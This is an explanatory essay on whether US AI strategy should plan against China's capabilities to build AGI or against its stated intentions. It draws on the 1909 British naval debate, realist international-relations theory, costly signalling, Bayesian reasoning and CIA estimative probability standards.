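# Planning against a rival's capabilities rather than its stated intentions in AI strategy

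## What it means to plan against capabilities instead of intentions

American policy on artificial intelligence (AI) depends in part on a judgement about whether China is trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) before the United States does. Some American officials and company leaders believe it is. Others think China is more interested in using existing AI in factories, phones and government offices. Even if they are right, the United States still has to decide whether it can plan as though China will never try to build AGI.

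An old military maxim is to prepare for what a rival can do rather than what it says it wants. A rival with no hostile plan today may form one later, when it is too late to prepare. Realists, who explain international politics mainly by the distribution of power among states, hold a version of the maxim for different reasons. In AI strategy, American planners following this maxim would study China's chips, engineers and electricity supply more closely than its leaders' speeches.

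In early 2025 ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese politics and technology, published a debate between a believer and a sceptic over whether China was racing to build AGI, and judged that the sceptic had the stronger case. It found little evidence of a race, although the founders of several Chinese start-ups said they wanted AGI. It also warned that this could change, for instance if the government or large investors began to pool scattered resources. But the piece covered only "intent, not capability", so a planner who accepts all of it would still need to assess China's capabilities, which the maxim puts ahead of intentions.

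### The terms

A capability is a course of action that a state or organisation has the means to carry out, whether or not it plans to. Landing an army by sea is a capability, for example, and the transport ships are the equipment it requires. The definition comes from military intelligence. Abbot Smith adapted it for civilian use in *Notes on 'Capabilities' in National Intelligence*, a paper from the early years of the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA). The paper defines a foreign capability as something another country could do that would affect American security.

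An intention is what a state plans to do with its capabilities, and a stated intention is what it says it plans to do. The two can differ because a government lies, or because it speaks honestly and later changes its mind. Much of the case for planning against capabilities rests on the second possibility.

AGI is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as skilled people, though definitions vary and the choice of definition affects the answer. ChinaTalk used a demanding one when it asked who believes that AI will surpass people in essentially all kinds of thinking within years. That is close to what others call superintelligence, AI that far outperforms people at nearly all intellectual tasks. A government could doubt that such AI is near and still want AI that can do an engineer's job. Racing means committing resources to reach AGI or superintelligence before a rival does, rather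 than following and applying what others build. The main resource in this argument is compute, the computing power (mainly specialised chips) that developers use to train and run AI models.

### Where the maxim comes from

Nobody has established who first stated the maxim. The Japan Times' *Defending Japan* (2022), an opinion article, credits the British diplomat Eyre Crowe with the view that trying to discover Germany's intentions was useless and that only its capabilities mattered. But in the document behind this claim, *Memorandum on the present state of British Relations with France and Germany* (1907), Crowe searched some twenty years of German diplomacy for the aims behind it and offered two possible explanations. Germany might be working deliberately towards domination of Europe and eventually the world, which would account for the navy it was tenaciously building. Or its policy might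 be the product of "vague, confused, and unpractical statesmanship", with no settled plan. Crowe saw a flaw in the first explanation, because a government with such a design would have kept Britain in good humour until it was ready to strike, and Germany had not.

He was weighing evidence about intentions. He did go on to argue that Britain need not choose between the two explanations, because a Germany that drifted into supremacy would be as dangerous as one that had planned it. But he reached that conclusion about two particular hypotheses after examining both, so it doesn't justify skipping the examination.

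A clear statement of the maxim comes from a House of Commons debate on 29 March 1909. Britain was alarmed that Germany was building dreadnoughts, a new type of battleship that outclassed all other warships. The government proposed to order four that year and asked for powers to order four more if necessary. The opposition wanted all eight ordered at once and moved a vote of censure. Germany had told the British government that it would not speed up its programme and would not have 13 dreadnoughts until the end of 1912.

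In the debate recorded in Hansard's *Vote of Censure*, Arthur Lee, who moved the censure, argued that Britain had to judge Germany by "what it can do when its present intention or necessities change" rather than by its present inclinations. He said he did not doubt German sincerity for a moment, but Germany's assurances could be out of date within a week, while a battleship took at least two years to build.

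The case for planning against capabilities depends on preparation taking longer than a rival needs to change its mind. When it does, the rival's present intentions, however well known, may have changed by the time the planner is ready. The case is weaker when preparation is fast, because a planner who could answer a new threat within weeks would lose little by waiting for the rival to make up its mind.

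### Singer's formula

Half a century later the political scientist J. David Singer put capability and intention into a single line. Greenhough, in *The origin of threat assessment*, traces to his 1958 article on the "armament-tension dilemma" an equation that defence analysts still use:

Perceived threat = estimated capability × estimated intent

Singer's formula describes the threat a government perceives from a rival, and both of its factors, capability and intent, are estimates. Neither has natural units, so the formula can help organise an argument but cannot settle one. The multiplication matters most, because the perceived threat is zero if either factor is zero. A government would perceive no threat from a friendly power with a large arsenal or from a bitter enemy with no weapons. Singer was writing about disarmament, and he proposed to reduce capability by placing weapons in the custody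 of the United Nations. Greenhough remarks that the Cold War threat disappeared because the intent did, when the Soviet Union fell.

If perceived threat is capability multiplied by intent, planning against capabilities means setting intent at 1, on a scale from 0 to 1, for every rival. Perceived threat then equals capability, and nothing a rival says or plans can change it. Someone who argues that the United States can relax because China is not racing sets intent at 0, so no amount of Chinese compute counts as a threat. Both are strong assumptions. For example, on arbitrary scales, a rival with a capability of 10 and an intent of 0.1 scores the same as one with a capability of 1 and an intent of 1. Setting intent at 1 for both makes the first look ten times as threatening as the second, while setting the first rival's intent at 0 makes it look like no threat.

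Lee's point about speed shows a gap in the formula, which doesn't specify a date. If preparations take two years, the planner needs estimates of capability and intent two years from now, so a zero that is accurate today may be the wrong number to use.

The formula also treats the two factors as separate, but in practice people infer one from the other. Lee, for example, could not believe that Germany would build what he called perhaps the greatest shipbuilding plant in the world and then leave it idle. Yet his own speech included an example of a country paying to create capacity and then leaving most of it unused. British armour makers had expanded at their government's request until they could produce 45,000 tons a year, but over the next two years they received orders for about one-sixth of what they could make.

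### Three versions of the maxim

People who invoke the maxim may mean any of three things, and evidence that sinks one version can leave another afloat.

In the weak version of planning against capabilities, the planner ignores what a rival says and infers its aims from its conduct. In March 1910 a member of Parliament asked whether a friendly speech by the German chancellor would lead to a smaller British naval budget. Reginald McKenna, the minister for the navy, replied that the budget did not assume that anyone was unfriendly (Hansard, 1910). It depended on what other countries spent on their navies, and he had heard no German minister propose to change the spending that German law prescribed. McKenna was treating the speech as cheap talk, a statement that a deceptive speaker can make as easily as an honest one. A planner who takes this view of China would set aside official assurances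 but still want to know where the money and the chips were going.

The strict version ignores intentions altogether, however good the evidence about them. Lee came close to it when he said that British naval supremacy had to be "absolutely independent of diplomatic results" and that the government must regard every foreign naval power as a potential enemy. On this view, ChinaTalk's finding is irrelevant, and even a far better study of the same question would be too. This approach protects the planner against deception and changes of heart, but it also requires preparing against states that have neither the wish nor any reason to attack.

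In the conditional version, a rival's capabilities determine how large a response the planner must be able to make, and evidence about its intentions determines when to make it. Sir Edward Grey, the Foreign Secretary, set this out in his answer to Lee. He accepted that the German declaration honestly described present plans, but he would not rely on it for the future because it was not binding. He distinguished Germany's intention to accelerate from its power to do so. Germany could stockpile gun mountings without breaking its word and use them if European politics changed.

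Grey proposed to secure the same power for Britain. The Admiralty had found British industry ahead of Germany's in hulls and engines and believed it was ahead in heavy guns, but was unsure about gun mountings, so it arranged for manufacturers to expand their capacity to make them within months. Britain would go ahead with four battleships and wait for evidence before ordering the other four. Grey maintained that waiting would cause no delay, because the last ship would be delivered as early if ordered in July as if ordered in March. Waiting might even help, because if some of the new German ships turned out to have a novel design, Britain would not already be committed to building eight ships of the present design.

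Opponents mocked the four conditional vessels as "phantom ships". In Hansard's *Shipbuilding Naval Policy*, a defender of the method answered that even a firm promise in March would have led to no action by July, and that governments had announced firm programmes in each of four earlier years and then cut them.

The conditional version is hard to keep to, as what happened next shows. Grey had said that definite news of German acceleration would be a reason to build, that a lack of news might be one too, and that any doubt would count in favour of safety. In late July the government decided to build all four ships, citing battleship construction in Austria-Hungary and Italy. A week later, according to Hansard (1909), a minister told the Commons that the government still accepted Germany's declaration as made in good faith and had received no earlier information of any change in German intentions.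 There may have been good reasons to build the ships even though the government's reading of Germany had not changed. But if every doubt counts in favour of building, evidence of peaceful intentions can delay a programme and will seldom stop it.

The conditional version also works only if evidence about intentions is worth waiting for. The political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo argues that assessments of the threat from a rising China depend on which indicators observers use to judge its intentions. So two planners who agree on Grey's method could look at the same country and act at different times.

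### The possible and the probable

These versions all involve a choice between planning for the possible and planning for the probable. In the first approach, a planner lists what a rival could do and prepares for every serious item on the list. In the second, the planner judges which items the rival is likely to choose and allocates resources accordingly. Worst-case planning is an extreme form of planning for the possible, in which the planner prepares for the most damaging thing a rival could do without weighing how likely it is.

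Smith wrote that some military teachers took this so far as to hold that a commander must treat every enemy capability as certain to be used and prepare to meet them all. He called the doctrine "somewhat academic" and doubted that any competent commander had ever followed it to the letter. States can do too many things for an estimate to cover them all. Britain could have conquered Iceland, and American interests would have suffered, but no American estimate needed to discuss it, because the conquest would have served no British purpose. Smith still wanted estimates to cover unlikely events that would do enough damage. He thought it highly improbable that the Soviet Union would deliberately risk general war with the United States, but he insisted that every estimate on the Soviet Union cover its capability to fight one.

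*Notes on Intelligence Estimates*, a reply to Smith, objected that he had misunderstood the military doctrine. According to the reply, an intelligence officer's estimate had always ended with the enemy's capabilities and, where the information allowed, the relative probability that the enemy would use each one. If that is right, the strict version of the maxim oversimplifies the military practice it is supposed to come from. In any case, a planner with a limited budget has to judge how likely different threats are, because choosing which dangers to leave uncovered involves that judgement even if the planner never states it.

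The argument about China often mixes the two kinds of planning. "China could reach AGI first" is a claim about what is possible, while "China is racing" is a claim about what it is doing now. Evidence that China is not racing makes a Chinese lead less likely but does not rule it out. Evidence that China could get there first, such as a count of its chips, does not show that anyone has decided to use the chips for that purpose.

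Planning against capabilities is harder with AI than it was with battleships. In 1909 both parties were arguing about a known object, because a dreadnought had a price, a design and a building time of two to three years, and Germany already had the yards. Nobody knows how much compute AGI requires or how long a determined effort would take. China has the means to try now, but turning those means into AGI would require people to decide to do it and to keep funding it. Any estimate of what China could do by a given year therefore includes a guess about what it will choose to do before then, and a planner who ignores intentions completely has no start date for the estimate. A planner can instead estimate breakout time, which is how long a rival would need to reach a stated level of AI capability after deciding to try. This leaves one unknown about intentions, the date of the decision. Breakout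 time can also change before that date, since the chips that Chinese companies buy for ordinary business could shorten it, much as German stocks of gun mountings would have shortened the building of a battleship.

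## Why realists distrust intentions, and what others reply

Realists have a general argument for setting a rival's intentions aside, which is that no evidence about a great power's plans is good enough to rely on. It has five steps:

1. No authority above states can enforce their promises or protect one state from another.
2. A state's intentions are private. They are plans in the minds of a few leaders, and other states cannot inspect them.
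3. Leaders have reasons to lie about their plans.
4. Plans can change faster than states can build forces.
5. A state should therefore prepare for what others can do.

The political scientist John Mearsheimer is the best-known defender of this reasoning. In an interview, *Conversations in International Relations* (2006), he called the lack of an enforcer the "911 problem" because a state under attack has no emergency number to call. Kenneth Waltz, the realist whose theory he was revising, had assumed only that states have no government above them and want to survive. Mearsheimer objected that this would not be enough to make states compete, because states that wanted only to survive would have no reason to attack, and so no reason to fear one another. He argued that fear arises only if states cannot rule out that another state has, or will later have, aggressive aims.

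Mearsheimer's theory therefore depends on uncertainty about intentions, and he said that anyone who showed that states can communicate their intentions would deal it "a mortal blow". His interviewers offered the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev as an example, since he cut back forces suited to a surprise attack and gradually won over Western governments that had suspected a trick. Mearsheimer answered that the Cold War ended because Soviet power collapsed. He also asked how, in general, a state could show that its aims were peaceful and would stay so. Gorbachev's example cannot easily settle the question, because cutting an army changes what a state can do as well as what others believe about its plans.

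Mearsheimer also goes much further than the maxim, arguing that states unsure of one another should try to dominate their regions, since the strongest state is the safest. Slenzok (2025), in *What is Wrong with Mearsheimer's Offensive Realism?*, replies that the attempt usually ends in disaster. Of the five bids Mearsheimer discusses, Napoleonic France, imperial Japan and Germany (twice) failed. Only the United States succeeded, and its neighbours were exceptionally weak. So an American planner could accept every reason for distrusting China's intentions without concluding that the United States must reach AGI first.

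### The evidence that Rosato rejects

Mearsheimer mostly asserted that intentions are unknowable. Sebastian Rosato, a political scientist at the University of Notre Dame, set out to prove it in an article, *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers* (2014/15), and then in a book, *Intentions in Great Power Politics* (2021). He condensed the article into a policy brief for the Belfer Center, *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course* (2015). By intentions he means plans to threaten or use force over the medium to long term. Even in a democracy, only a handful of people know these plans, and they can lie if asked. Most scholars accept this but think outsiders can infer the plans from other evidence, so Rosato examines each kind of evidence in turn.

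Some scholars judge a rival's intentions by what sort of state it is. Rosato answers that a state's goals are hard to establish, since historians with full access to the archives still argue over whether Imperial Germany and the Soviet Union wanted security or domination. Even an observer who knew a state's goals would not know its plans, because a state that wants only security may decide to get it by destroying a rival. He also does not trust democracy as a sign of peaceful plans, because elected leaders can use their privileged information and their authority over security policy to get the wars they want.

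The difference between goals and plans matters for AGI too. A Chinese government with only defensive aims might race to build AGI because it feared what the United States would do with a lead. A government that wanted technological supremacy might still have no plan to build AGI. *Understanding the Challenge of China’s Rise*, a review of research in English and Chinese, likewise argues that scholars need a definition of intentions that distinguishes them from aspirations, motives and goals.

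Rosato doubts that even arms policy reveals a state's intentions. A state could signal peaceful intentions by cutting its forces or buying only defensive weapons, but he argues that great powers rarely make deep cuts, which would leave them vulnerable, and that most weapons serve both attack and defence. Governments at the World Disarmament Conference of 1932 tried to separate offensive weapons from defensive ones and failed. AI chips are similarly hard to classify, because a company can often use the same chips to run a chatbot or to train a frontier model.

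He gives even less weight to membership in international institutions. The League of Nations and the United Nations did not require their members to renounce force explicitly, and nobody can make a powerful state follow the rules it helped to write. He thinks past conduct is a guide only while the same leader pursues the same goals in the same circumstances at home and abroad, which seldom lasts.

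He thinks the worst difficulty, which underlies the others, is that intentions change. New leaders take office, existing ones change their minds, and a shift in power or a new technology gives everyone a reason to revise their plans. A recent dispute about China supports him. David Kang, Jackie Wong and Zenobia Chan had read official Chinese statements as evidence of stable aims. Doshi, Ghiselli and colleagues (2026), in *Correspondence*, replied that even if the goals had stayed the same, China had become more willing to take risks as its capabilities grew, and pointed to its clashes with its neighbours. If intentions follow capabilities in this way, a rival that is not racing while chips are scarce may start once it has plenty of them.

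Rosato's book tests the theory on five relationships in which other scholars thought great powers had come to trust each other, such as Britain and the United States from 1895 to 1906 and the two superpowers from 1985 to 1990. He concludes that in every case each side remained acutely uncertain about the other's intentions and kept competing for security. Irfan (2023), in a review also titled *Intentions in Great Power Politics*, largely accepts this but asks how a state, rather than a person, can have an intention. The question matters in practice to anyone studying China's AI, where a start-up's founder may want AGI while the ministries want better factories.

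The British case also shows that a government can distinguish between capable rivals without trusting them, which is compatible with Rosato's thesis. According to Irfan, Britain stopped competing with the United States because it was short of resources and had other adversaries, while the United States was far away and not a first-rank threat. Britain judged the Americans less dangerous than others and moved its effort accordingly, which it could not have done if it had treated all capable rivals alike.

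Rosato argues, with strong evidence, that states cannot be confident about one another's intentions. But evidence that falls well short of giving them confidence can still justify a different budget. His argument also concerns plans to use force, which a few people can keep secret until the day of the attack. Racing to AGI means committing chips, money and engineers for years. A government could hide some of that, but it would have much more to hide than it would with a war plan.

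### The replies to Rosato

In *Correspondence*, Glaser, Kydd and colleagues (2015) replied to Rosato's article in the journal that had published it. Each of the four already had a theory of how states learn about each other. Mark Haas had argued that leaders judge how threatening another state is by how far its ideology differs from their own. John Owen had argued that liberal democracies recognise one another as liberal and expect peace. Rosato's main counterexample to such theories is the First World War, in which Germany fought four other powers that he classes as liberal. The German chancellor answered to the emperor and not to parliament, so it is doubtful that Germany was liberal, which weakens the counterexample. Even if both theories are right, they give little reassurance about China, which differs from the United States in both ideology and form of government.

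The work of Charles Glaser and Andrew Kydd bears more directly on AI. Both argued that a state can reveal its motives through its actions, even to a rival that distrusts it, if a state with worse motives would have too much to lose by acting the same way.

Rosato replied in the same exchange and later devoted a chapter of his book, *Against Optimism*, to rejecting six arguments for thinking that intentions are knowable. The one that most deserves attention is that several clues, each weak alone, can be dependable in combination. The arithmetic supports this if the clues are independent. Suppose that a planner puts the chance that a rival is racing at 30% and then sees three independent clues, each twice as likely to come from a state that is not racing. The estimate falls to about 5%. But a government that has decided to deceive can arrange a reassuring speech, budget and treaty all at once,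 so combining clues helps only if at least some of them are hard to fake.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

A signal is harder to fake when a liar would lose more by sending it. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* explains the problem in terms of resolve, the willingness to fight. Everyone knows that an irresolute leader has a reason to bluff, so no one believes a resolute leader's word alone. To be believed, the resolute leader has to send a costly signal, which is an action whose burden or risk would probably deter an irresolute leader. Statements that carry no such burden or risk are called cheap talk.

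*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two ways leaders can make their signals credible. They can tie their hands by making a public commitment that their own people will punish them for breaking. Or they can sink costs by doing something expensive at the outset, such as mobilising troops, and bear the expense whatever happens later.

Expense alone will not do when a state wants to show that it is *not* racing. A government could sink billions into a research institute for peaceful AI, and a racer could easily afford the same gesture. The state has to give up something that a racer needs more than it does. Let *B* be what a state gains if others believe that it is not racing. The signal separates honest states from deceivers when

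cost to a non-racer < *B* < cost to a racer

Suppose a state would gain 10, in arbitrary units, from convincing its rival that it isn't racing, because the rival would then relax its trade restrictions. If the state diverted most of its chips away from research, it would lose 4 if it wasn't racing, since it had little use for them there, and 30 if it was. Only a non-racer would gain overall by diverting them, so a rival that saw this happen could conclude that the state wasn't racing. A racer and a non-racer would both deny racing, since neither loses anything by doing so, and the rival therefore couldn't use a denial to tell them apart.

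Yoder and Haynes (2020) say realists and their critics disagree about whether states can credibly signal that they mean no harm. Offensive realists like Mearsheimer argue that states have to assume the worst, even when neither side means any harm. The critics answer that a peaceful and rational state should always be able to find a gesture that gives up enough to be convincing but isn't too dangerous to risk. Yoder and Haynes also note that there is little empirical work on reassurance between states.

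"Always" seems too strong for AGI. If a Chinese government believed that the first to build AGI would hold a lasting advantage, giving up chips could harm it greatly even if it was not racing, because the United States might be. Once that harm outweighs the benefit of being believed, states that are not racing stop sending the signal too, and its absence is no longer evidence that a state is racing. A larger prize also gives a racer more to gain from deceiving its rival. For both reasons, reassurance is easiest while neither side thinks AGI is close.

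Even cheap talk can sometimes carry information. *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager 2010) models a state that, when it comes to see another as hostile, may arm, look for allies or strike first, as well as give way or stand firm. In this model, a mere statement can change what an adversary believes, probably because hostile words invite a hostile response, which gives a state reason not to use them lightly. By the same reasoning, a Chinese announcement of a crash programme to build AGI would deserve more attention than a denial of one, because the announcement would invite countermeasures.

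### How much a piece of evidence should count

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, shows how different these kinds of evidence are. The numbers that follow are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for China or any other state.

Suppose a planner starts with a 30% probability that a rival is racing. Out of 1,000 such rivals, 300 would be racing and 700 would not. Suppose also that racers deny racing 90% of the time, while non-racers truthfully deny it 95% of the time and otherwise prefer to keep others guessing. Then 270 racers and 665 non-racers would issue denials. Racers make up about 29% of those 935 rivals, so a denial barely changes the planner's estimate.

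Suppose instead that the rival commits most of its scarce chips to serving existing products. Only 10% of racers would do this, because they need the chips for research, but 60% of non-racers would. That gives 30 racers and 420 non-racers, so the probability of a race falls to 30 in 450, or about 7%.

| What the planner observes | Share of racers | Share of non-racers | Estimate, starting from 30% |
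|---|---|---|---|
| The rival denies that it is racing | 90% | 95% | 29% |
| The rival does not deny it | 10% | 5% | 46% |
| The rival commits most of its chips to existing products | 10% | 60% | 7% |

The ratio between the two shares determines how much the planner learns from each observation. A racer is nearly as likely as a non-racer to issue a denial, but a non-racer is six times as likely to make the chip decision. The middle row fits Trager's point because the planner learns more when a rival fails to issue the usual denial than when it issues one.

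The 7% depends heavily on what share of racers would make the same chip decision as a disguise. If 30% of them would, rather than 10%, the estimate would fall only from 30% to about 18%. If 60% would, the decision would be uninformative and the estimate would stay at 30%. Much of the disagreement between Rosato and his critics is about this number. A planner can examine it by asking what a racer would lose by making the same decision.

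Rosato's warning about the future can be included in the calculation. If one in ten of the non-racers decides to start racing each year, and no racer gives up, the 7% rises to about 32% after three years, slightly above where the planner started. Evidence about intentions therefore becomes outdated, but it was still worth having, because without it the planner's estimate after three years would be about 49%. A planner who keeps watching can also replace old evidence with new.

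### Whether a small chance is enough

A realist may accept the arithmetic but deny that it matters, arguing that 7% is not zero and the danger is too great not to prepare for. Brooks, in *Dueling Realisms* (1997), found that realists disagree on this point. Neorealists, among whom he counts Waltz and Mearsheimer, think states react to the mere possibility of attack, while those he calls postclassical realists think states react to its probability. Both groups agree that no authority protects states and that every state must look after itself.

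Brooks identified three reasons that neorealists give for worst-case planning: war can destroy a state, nobody can be completely certain of another's intentions, and only a state's own defences protect it reliably. He accepted that all three might be true but denied that they compel a rational state to plan for the worst. Neorealists also have to assume that states are extremely fearful, and he thought their theory depended mostly on this psychological assumption and much less on the lack of a world government.

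The two kinds of realist give different advice when security competes with prosperity. In neorealist theory, immediate military preparedness always comes first. A postclassical realist would let a government accept slightly weaker defences in exchange for a large economic gain, if an attack was unlikely enough. Britain in the mid-1930s and the Soviet Union in the late 1980s both put their economies ahead of the strongest possible protection, though Britain misjudged the probability of an attack.

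When recommending policy, Mearsheimer himself weighed what a rival would probably do, given its interests. His interviewers suggested that, by his own logic, the United States had been right to invade Iraq in 2003, because nobody could be sure that a nuclear-armed Iraq would keep its weapons from terrorists over the next 10 or 15 years. He agreed that the future is never certain, but he had favoured containment. He reasoned that Saddam Hussein would not give a nuclear weapon to a group he could not control, because the United States might destroy him for it, and that the war was likely to be a disaster.

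Governments do not generally follow the strict version of the maxim. The political scientist David Edelstein studied how established powers respond to a rising one whose aims are unclear. As the Takshashila Institution's *Why Great Powers Procrastinate* summarises his work, they face a "now-or-later dilemma" and often put off the confrontation. They cooperate for the short-term benefits while the rising power bides its time, and turn to competition when it becomes assertive. Rosato and Edelstein both cite Deng Xiaoping's advice that China should hide its capabilities and wait. Rosato thinks such advice gives other states more reason for suspicion, while Edelstein uses it to explain why they relaxed.

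Edelstein's finding counts against the claim that uncertainty forces states to compete, but it doesn't show that waiting was wise. A government that puts off its preparations until a rival acts assertively may start too late, as Lee complained in 1909. But if it prepares at once, the rival may see this as a threat and respond in kind (the security dilemma).

These objections defeat the strict version of the maxim, which is to disregard intentions however good the evidence. It requires either the claim that all evidence about intentions is worthless, which Rosato's arguments do not establish, or a rule that any possibility of disaster outweighs any downside, which Mearsheimer did not follow over Iraq. The weak version, which is to discount what a rival says and study what it does, holds with one amendment: a planner should take notice when a rival says something that it would hurt its own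 interests to say. The best argument for the conditional version is that plans tend to change. A planner who sees China using its AI chips for existing products has good reason to hold back some of the response, but should keep the means to expand it, because that evidence will be worth much less in three years.

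## How US intelligence estimates separate capabilities from intentions

A planner who follows the conditional version of the maxim needs one estimate of what a rival can do and another of what it plans to do. American intelligence agencies have tried to keep these estimates separate since the early Cold War, but have only partly succeeded. A state can do far more things than any report could list, and analysts have to judge what the state is likely to want when they choose which ones to include.

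### From raw reports to a list of capabilities

The CIA borrowed its method from the armed forces. An intelligence officer first gathers reports on the terrain, the weather, and the enemy's troops, supplies and morale. Smith pointed out that these reports are not yet a statement of capabilities. The officer still has to work out which courses of action the enemy is physically able to take, and which of those would affect the commander's mission.

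Before anyone used the list, Smith wanted analysts to test each capability against known facts, see which ones the other country could carry out at the same time, and work out what each would mean for both sides. The second check matters in AI because a country might have enough chips to train one enormous model or to run chatbots for its whole population, but not enough to do both at once.

Military teachers adopted this method after the First World War to replace guesswork. Kehm writes in *Notes on Some Aspects of Intelligence Estimates*, his reply to Smith, that officers had previously tried to guess the enemy's mission and deduce its moves from that. One instructor argued for the change by citing a German general who had changed his mind four times in a day and issued three different orders. The reformers also thought the old doctrine came close to urging officers to guess the worst the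 enemy could do and stake everything on that guess. The capabilities doctrine therefore began partly as a reaction against worst-case planning, though it can now be used to justify such planning.

### Gross and net capability

A gross capability is what a state could do if nobody opposed it. Smith's example was that China could send about 150,000 troops to Indochina and supply them there. That statement left open whether the United States could stop them. A net capability is what a state could achieve against the opposition it would meet. Smith cited the judgment that China could take the island of Quemoy if only Chinese Nationalist forces defended it.

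A state's gross capability changes only when its own strength changes, but its net capability also depends on what others do. Reaching AGI *first* is a matter of net capability. Suppose, purely for illustration, that China could build AGI in six years and American companies could build it in four. China could not then reach AGI first. If the American companies slowed down and took seven years, China could get there first even though its gross capability had not changed.

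Kehm disliked the two terms. He argued that the Soviet Union could do almost anything if unopposed, so a claim about its capabilities is meaningful only if it specifies the circumstances. He preferred the term "basic" capabilities for things other countries could not normally interfere with, such as the number of hydrogen bombs the Soviet Union could stockpile by 1959. Even that category fits AI badly, because the number of chips China can get is affected by other countries' decisions about selling them.

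Net estimates caused trouble inside the American government because they required intelligence officers to judge American forces. Critics warned them not to "G-2 our own policy", using the army's name for its intelligence staff. They argued that commanders should decide how to respond to the enemy and that intelligence officers did not know American war plans. Smith complained that, as a result, no national estimate explained how a Soviet invasion of continental Europe would probably turn out. Policymakers needed an answer and sometimes had to supply their own "off the cuff". Smith thought the objections were overdone and saw the taboo already weakening. Kehm wanted intelligence officers and planners to play out such conflicts together because neither group knew enough about both sides.

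AI poses the same problem. To judge whether China would win a race to AGI, an agency would have to compare China's progress with that of the leading American companies, which keep much of theirs secret.

### How intentions return

To keep the list short, Smith let analysts drop a capability if it was unimportant or if the other state was unlikely to use it. He gave three grounds for judging its use unlikely, and each depends on a view of what the other state would choose.

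Analysts could drop a capability from an estimate if using it would serve none of the state's purposes. For example, they could ignore the chance that the Soviet Union would give up its satellite states and retire into isolation, because this ran against its basic aims. But Smith warned that aims change, and that a state can pursue several conflicting ones at once. Before dropping a capability for this reason, an analyst had to be very sure that the aim was genuine, deeply felt and almost certain to govern the state's actions.

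A country's rulers may also be unable to bring themselves to take the action, for political, moral or psychological reasons. Smith thought this made an American preventive war against the Soviet Union unlikely. Yet few would have predicted that the Yugoslav leader Tito could turn against Stalin, or that the United States could abandon isolationism. Smith advised rejecting many capabilities as improbable "but none as impossible".

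Estimators may also exclude an action because its consequences would be so bad that it would not be worth taking. This test excluded very little in practice, because most ruinous actions fail the other tests anyway, and Smith kept the rest, such as general war, because they were important.

Sceptics about a Chinese race to AGI can make an argument of each kind: that China wants better factories and has little use for AGI, that the Communist Party would never build a machine it might not control, or that a crash programme would cost too much and provoke the United States. All three arguments are about what Chinese leaders would choose, so a planner cannot assess them by counting chips. Even if all three are right, an estimate that followed Smith's rules would still include a Chinese attempt at AGI, marked as improbable, because the consequences would be so great if it happened.

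Kehm argued that worst-case planning also contains a hidden judgment about intentions. He quoted an officer, later a general, who taught his subordinates to pick the plan with the best chance against the enemy's most dangerous capability. Kehm objected that this assumes the enemy will use that capability. Under the doctrine as he understood it, the commander had to consider all the enemy's capabilities and might accept slightly more risk to succeed with much smaller losses. He proposed making judgments about intentions explicit by adding a paragraph on "enemy intentions" to the standard military forms, which would set out the evidence or state that there were no reliable indications.

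Under current American military doctrine, officers assess both an adversary's capabilities and its intentions. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Intelligence Preparation of the Operational Environment* (2014) sets out how to identify an adversary's possible courses of action. According to a summary by The Lightning Press, a publisher of military handbooks, the process ends by identifying the adversary's most likely course and the one most dangerous to friendly forces. Officers need a view of the adversary's intentions to identify the most likely course, but they can identify the most dangerous one knowing only what the adversary can do and how much damage would follow.

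China's most likely course might be to keep applying AI widely while following close behind the American companies, and its most dangerous might be a secret, concentrated push for AGI. But these two leave out many other courses. For example, a Chinese start-up might reach the frontier on its own and only then attract state backing, which might be neither the most likely course nor the most dangerous. Smith would have shown policymakers two to half a dozen possibilities and explained why analysts thought each one more or less likely.

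### Words for what nobody knows

American analysts discovered early that they did not share a vocabulary for probability, which they needed to rank possibilities. From 1952 to 1967, former Yale historian Sherman Kent chaired the board that produced National Intelligence Estimates (NIEs), the formal joint judgments of the US intelligence agencies. In *Sherman Kent and the Board of National Estimates* (1994), a CIA collection of his essays, the editor Donald Steury quotes Kent's remark that estimating "is what you do when you do not know".

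In *Words of Estimative Probability*, Kent distinguished two kinds of uncertainty. He imagined an officer giving a briefing on aerial photographs. The officer can state as a fact that there is a new airfield with a 10,000-foot runway. From the aircraft parked there, he can judge that it is almost certainly a military airfield, which is something that somebody else knows. He can also suggest that the country will probably lengthen the runway, but there may be nothing to know yet because its leaders may not have decided.

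A satellite photograph could establish that a Chinese company has built a large data centre, and analysts might judge from the power supply and cooling equipment that it almost certainly houses AI chips. But the company may not know whether it will use those chips to pursue AGI three years from now. Better spying can uncover a secret plan, but it won't help if nobody has made the decision yet. Much of the uncertainty about a future Chinese race to AGI may be of this kind.

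Kent had learned in 1951 that people could take the same phrase to mean very different odds. An NIE that year described a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia in 1951 as a "serious possibility", and a State Department official asked him what odds he had in mind. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which jolted the official, who had taken the phrase to mean much less. Kent then asked the other members of his board, who had all agreed to the wording, and their odds ranged from 20 to 80 up to 80 to 20. Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* later reported a survey that found general agreement on the meaning of "probable" and much disagreement about other terms.

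Kent and a colleague drew up a scale that matched a few phrases to numbers. They also wanted analysts to use "possible" without any adjective, and only for important events whose odds nobody could estimate. Readers who saw the word alone would know they might need a contingency plan. Many of Kent's colleagues ignored the scale or laughed at it, and he gave up trying to have it printed in every NIE.

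The agencies eventually adopted a scale of this kind. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates them, made it compulsory in its *Analytic Standards* (2015), also known as Intelligence Community Directive 203. The two scales compare roughly as follows.

| ODNI's term | Probability | Kent's nearest term | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Almost certainly not | 2–12% |
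| Very unlikely | 5–20% | (none) | |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Probably not | 20–40% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Chances about even | 40–60% |
| Likely | 55–80% | Probable | 63–87% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | (none) | |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 87–99% |

Analysts must also distinguish likelihood from confidence, which is how strong they think the basis for their judgment is. Suppose two analysts both put the chance that China is racing at 15%, but one has read a handful of speeches and the other has seen the laboratories' internal budgets. Both would write "very unlikely", but the one who read only speeches should report lower confidence and be readier to change the estimate given new evidence. Directive 203 bars analysts from putting a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence, because readers confuse them.

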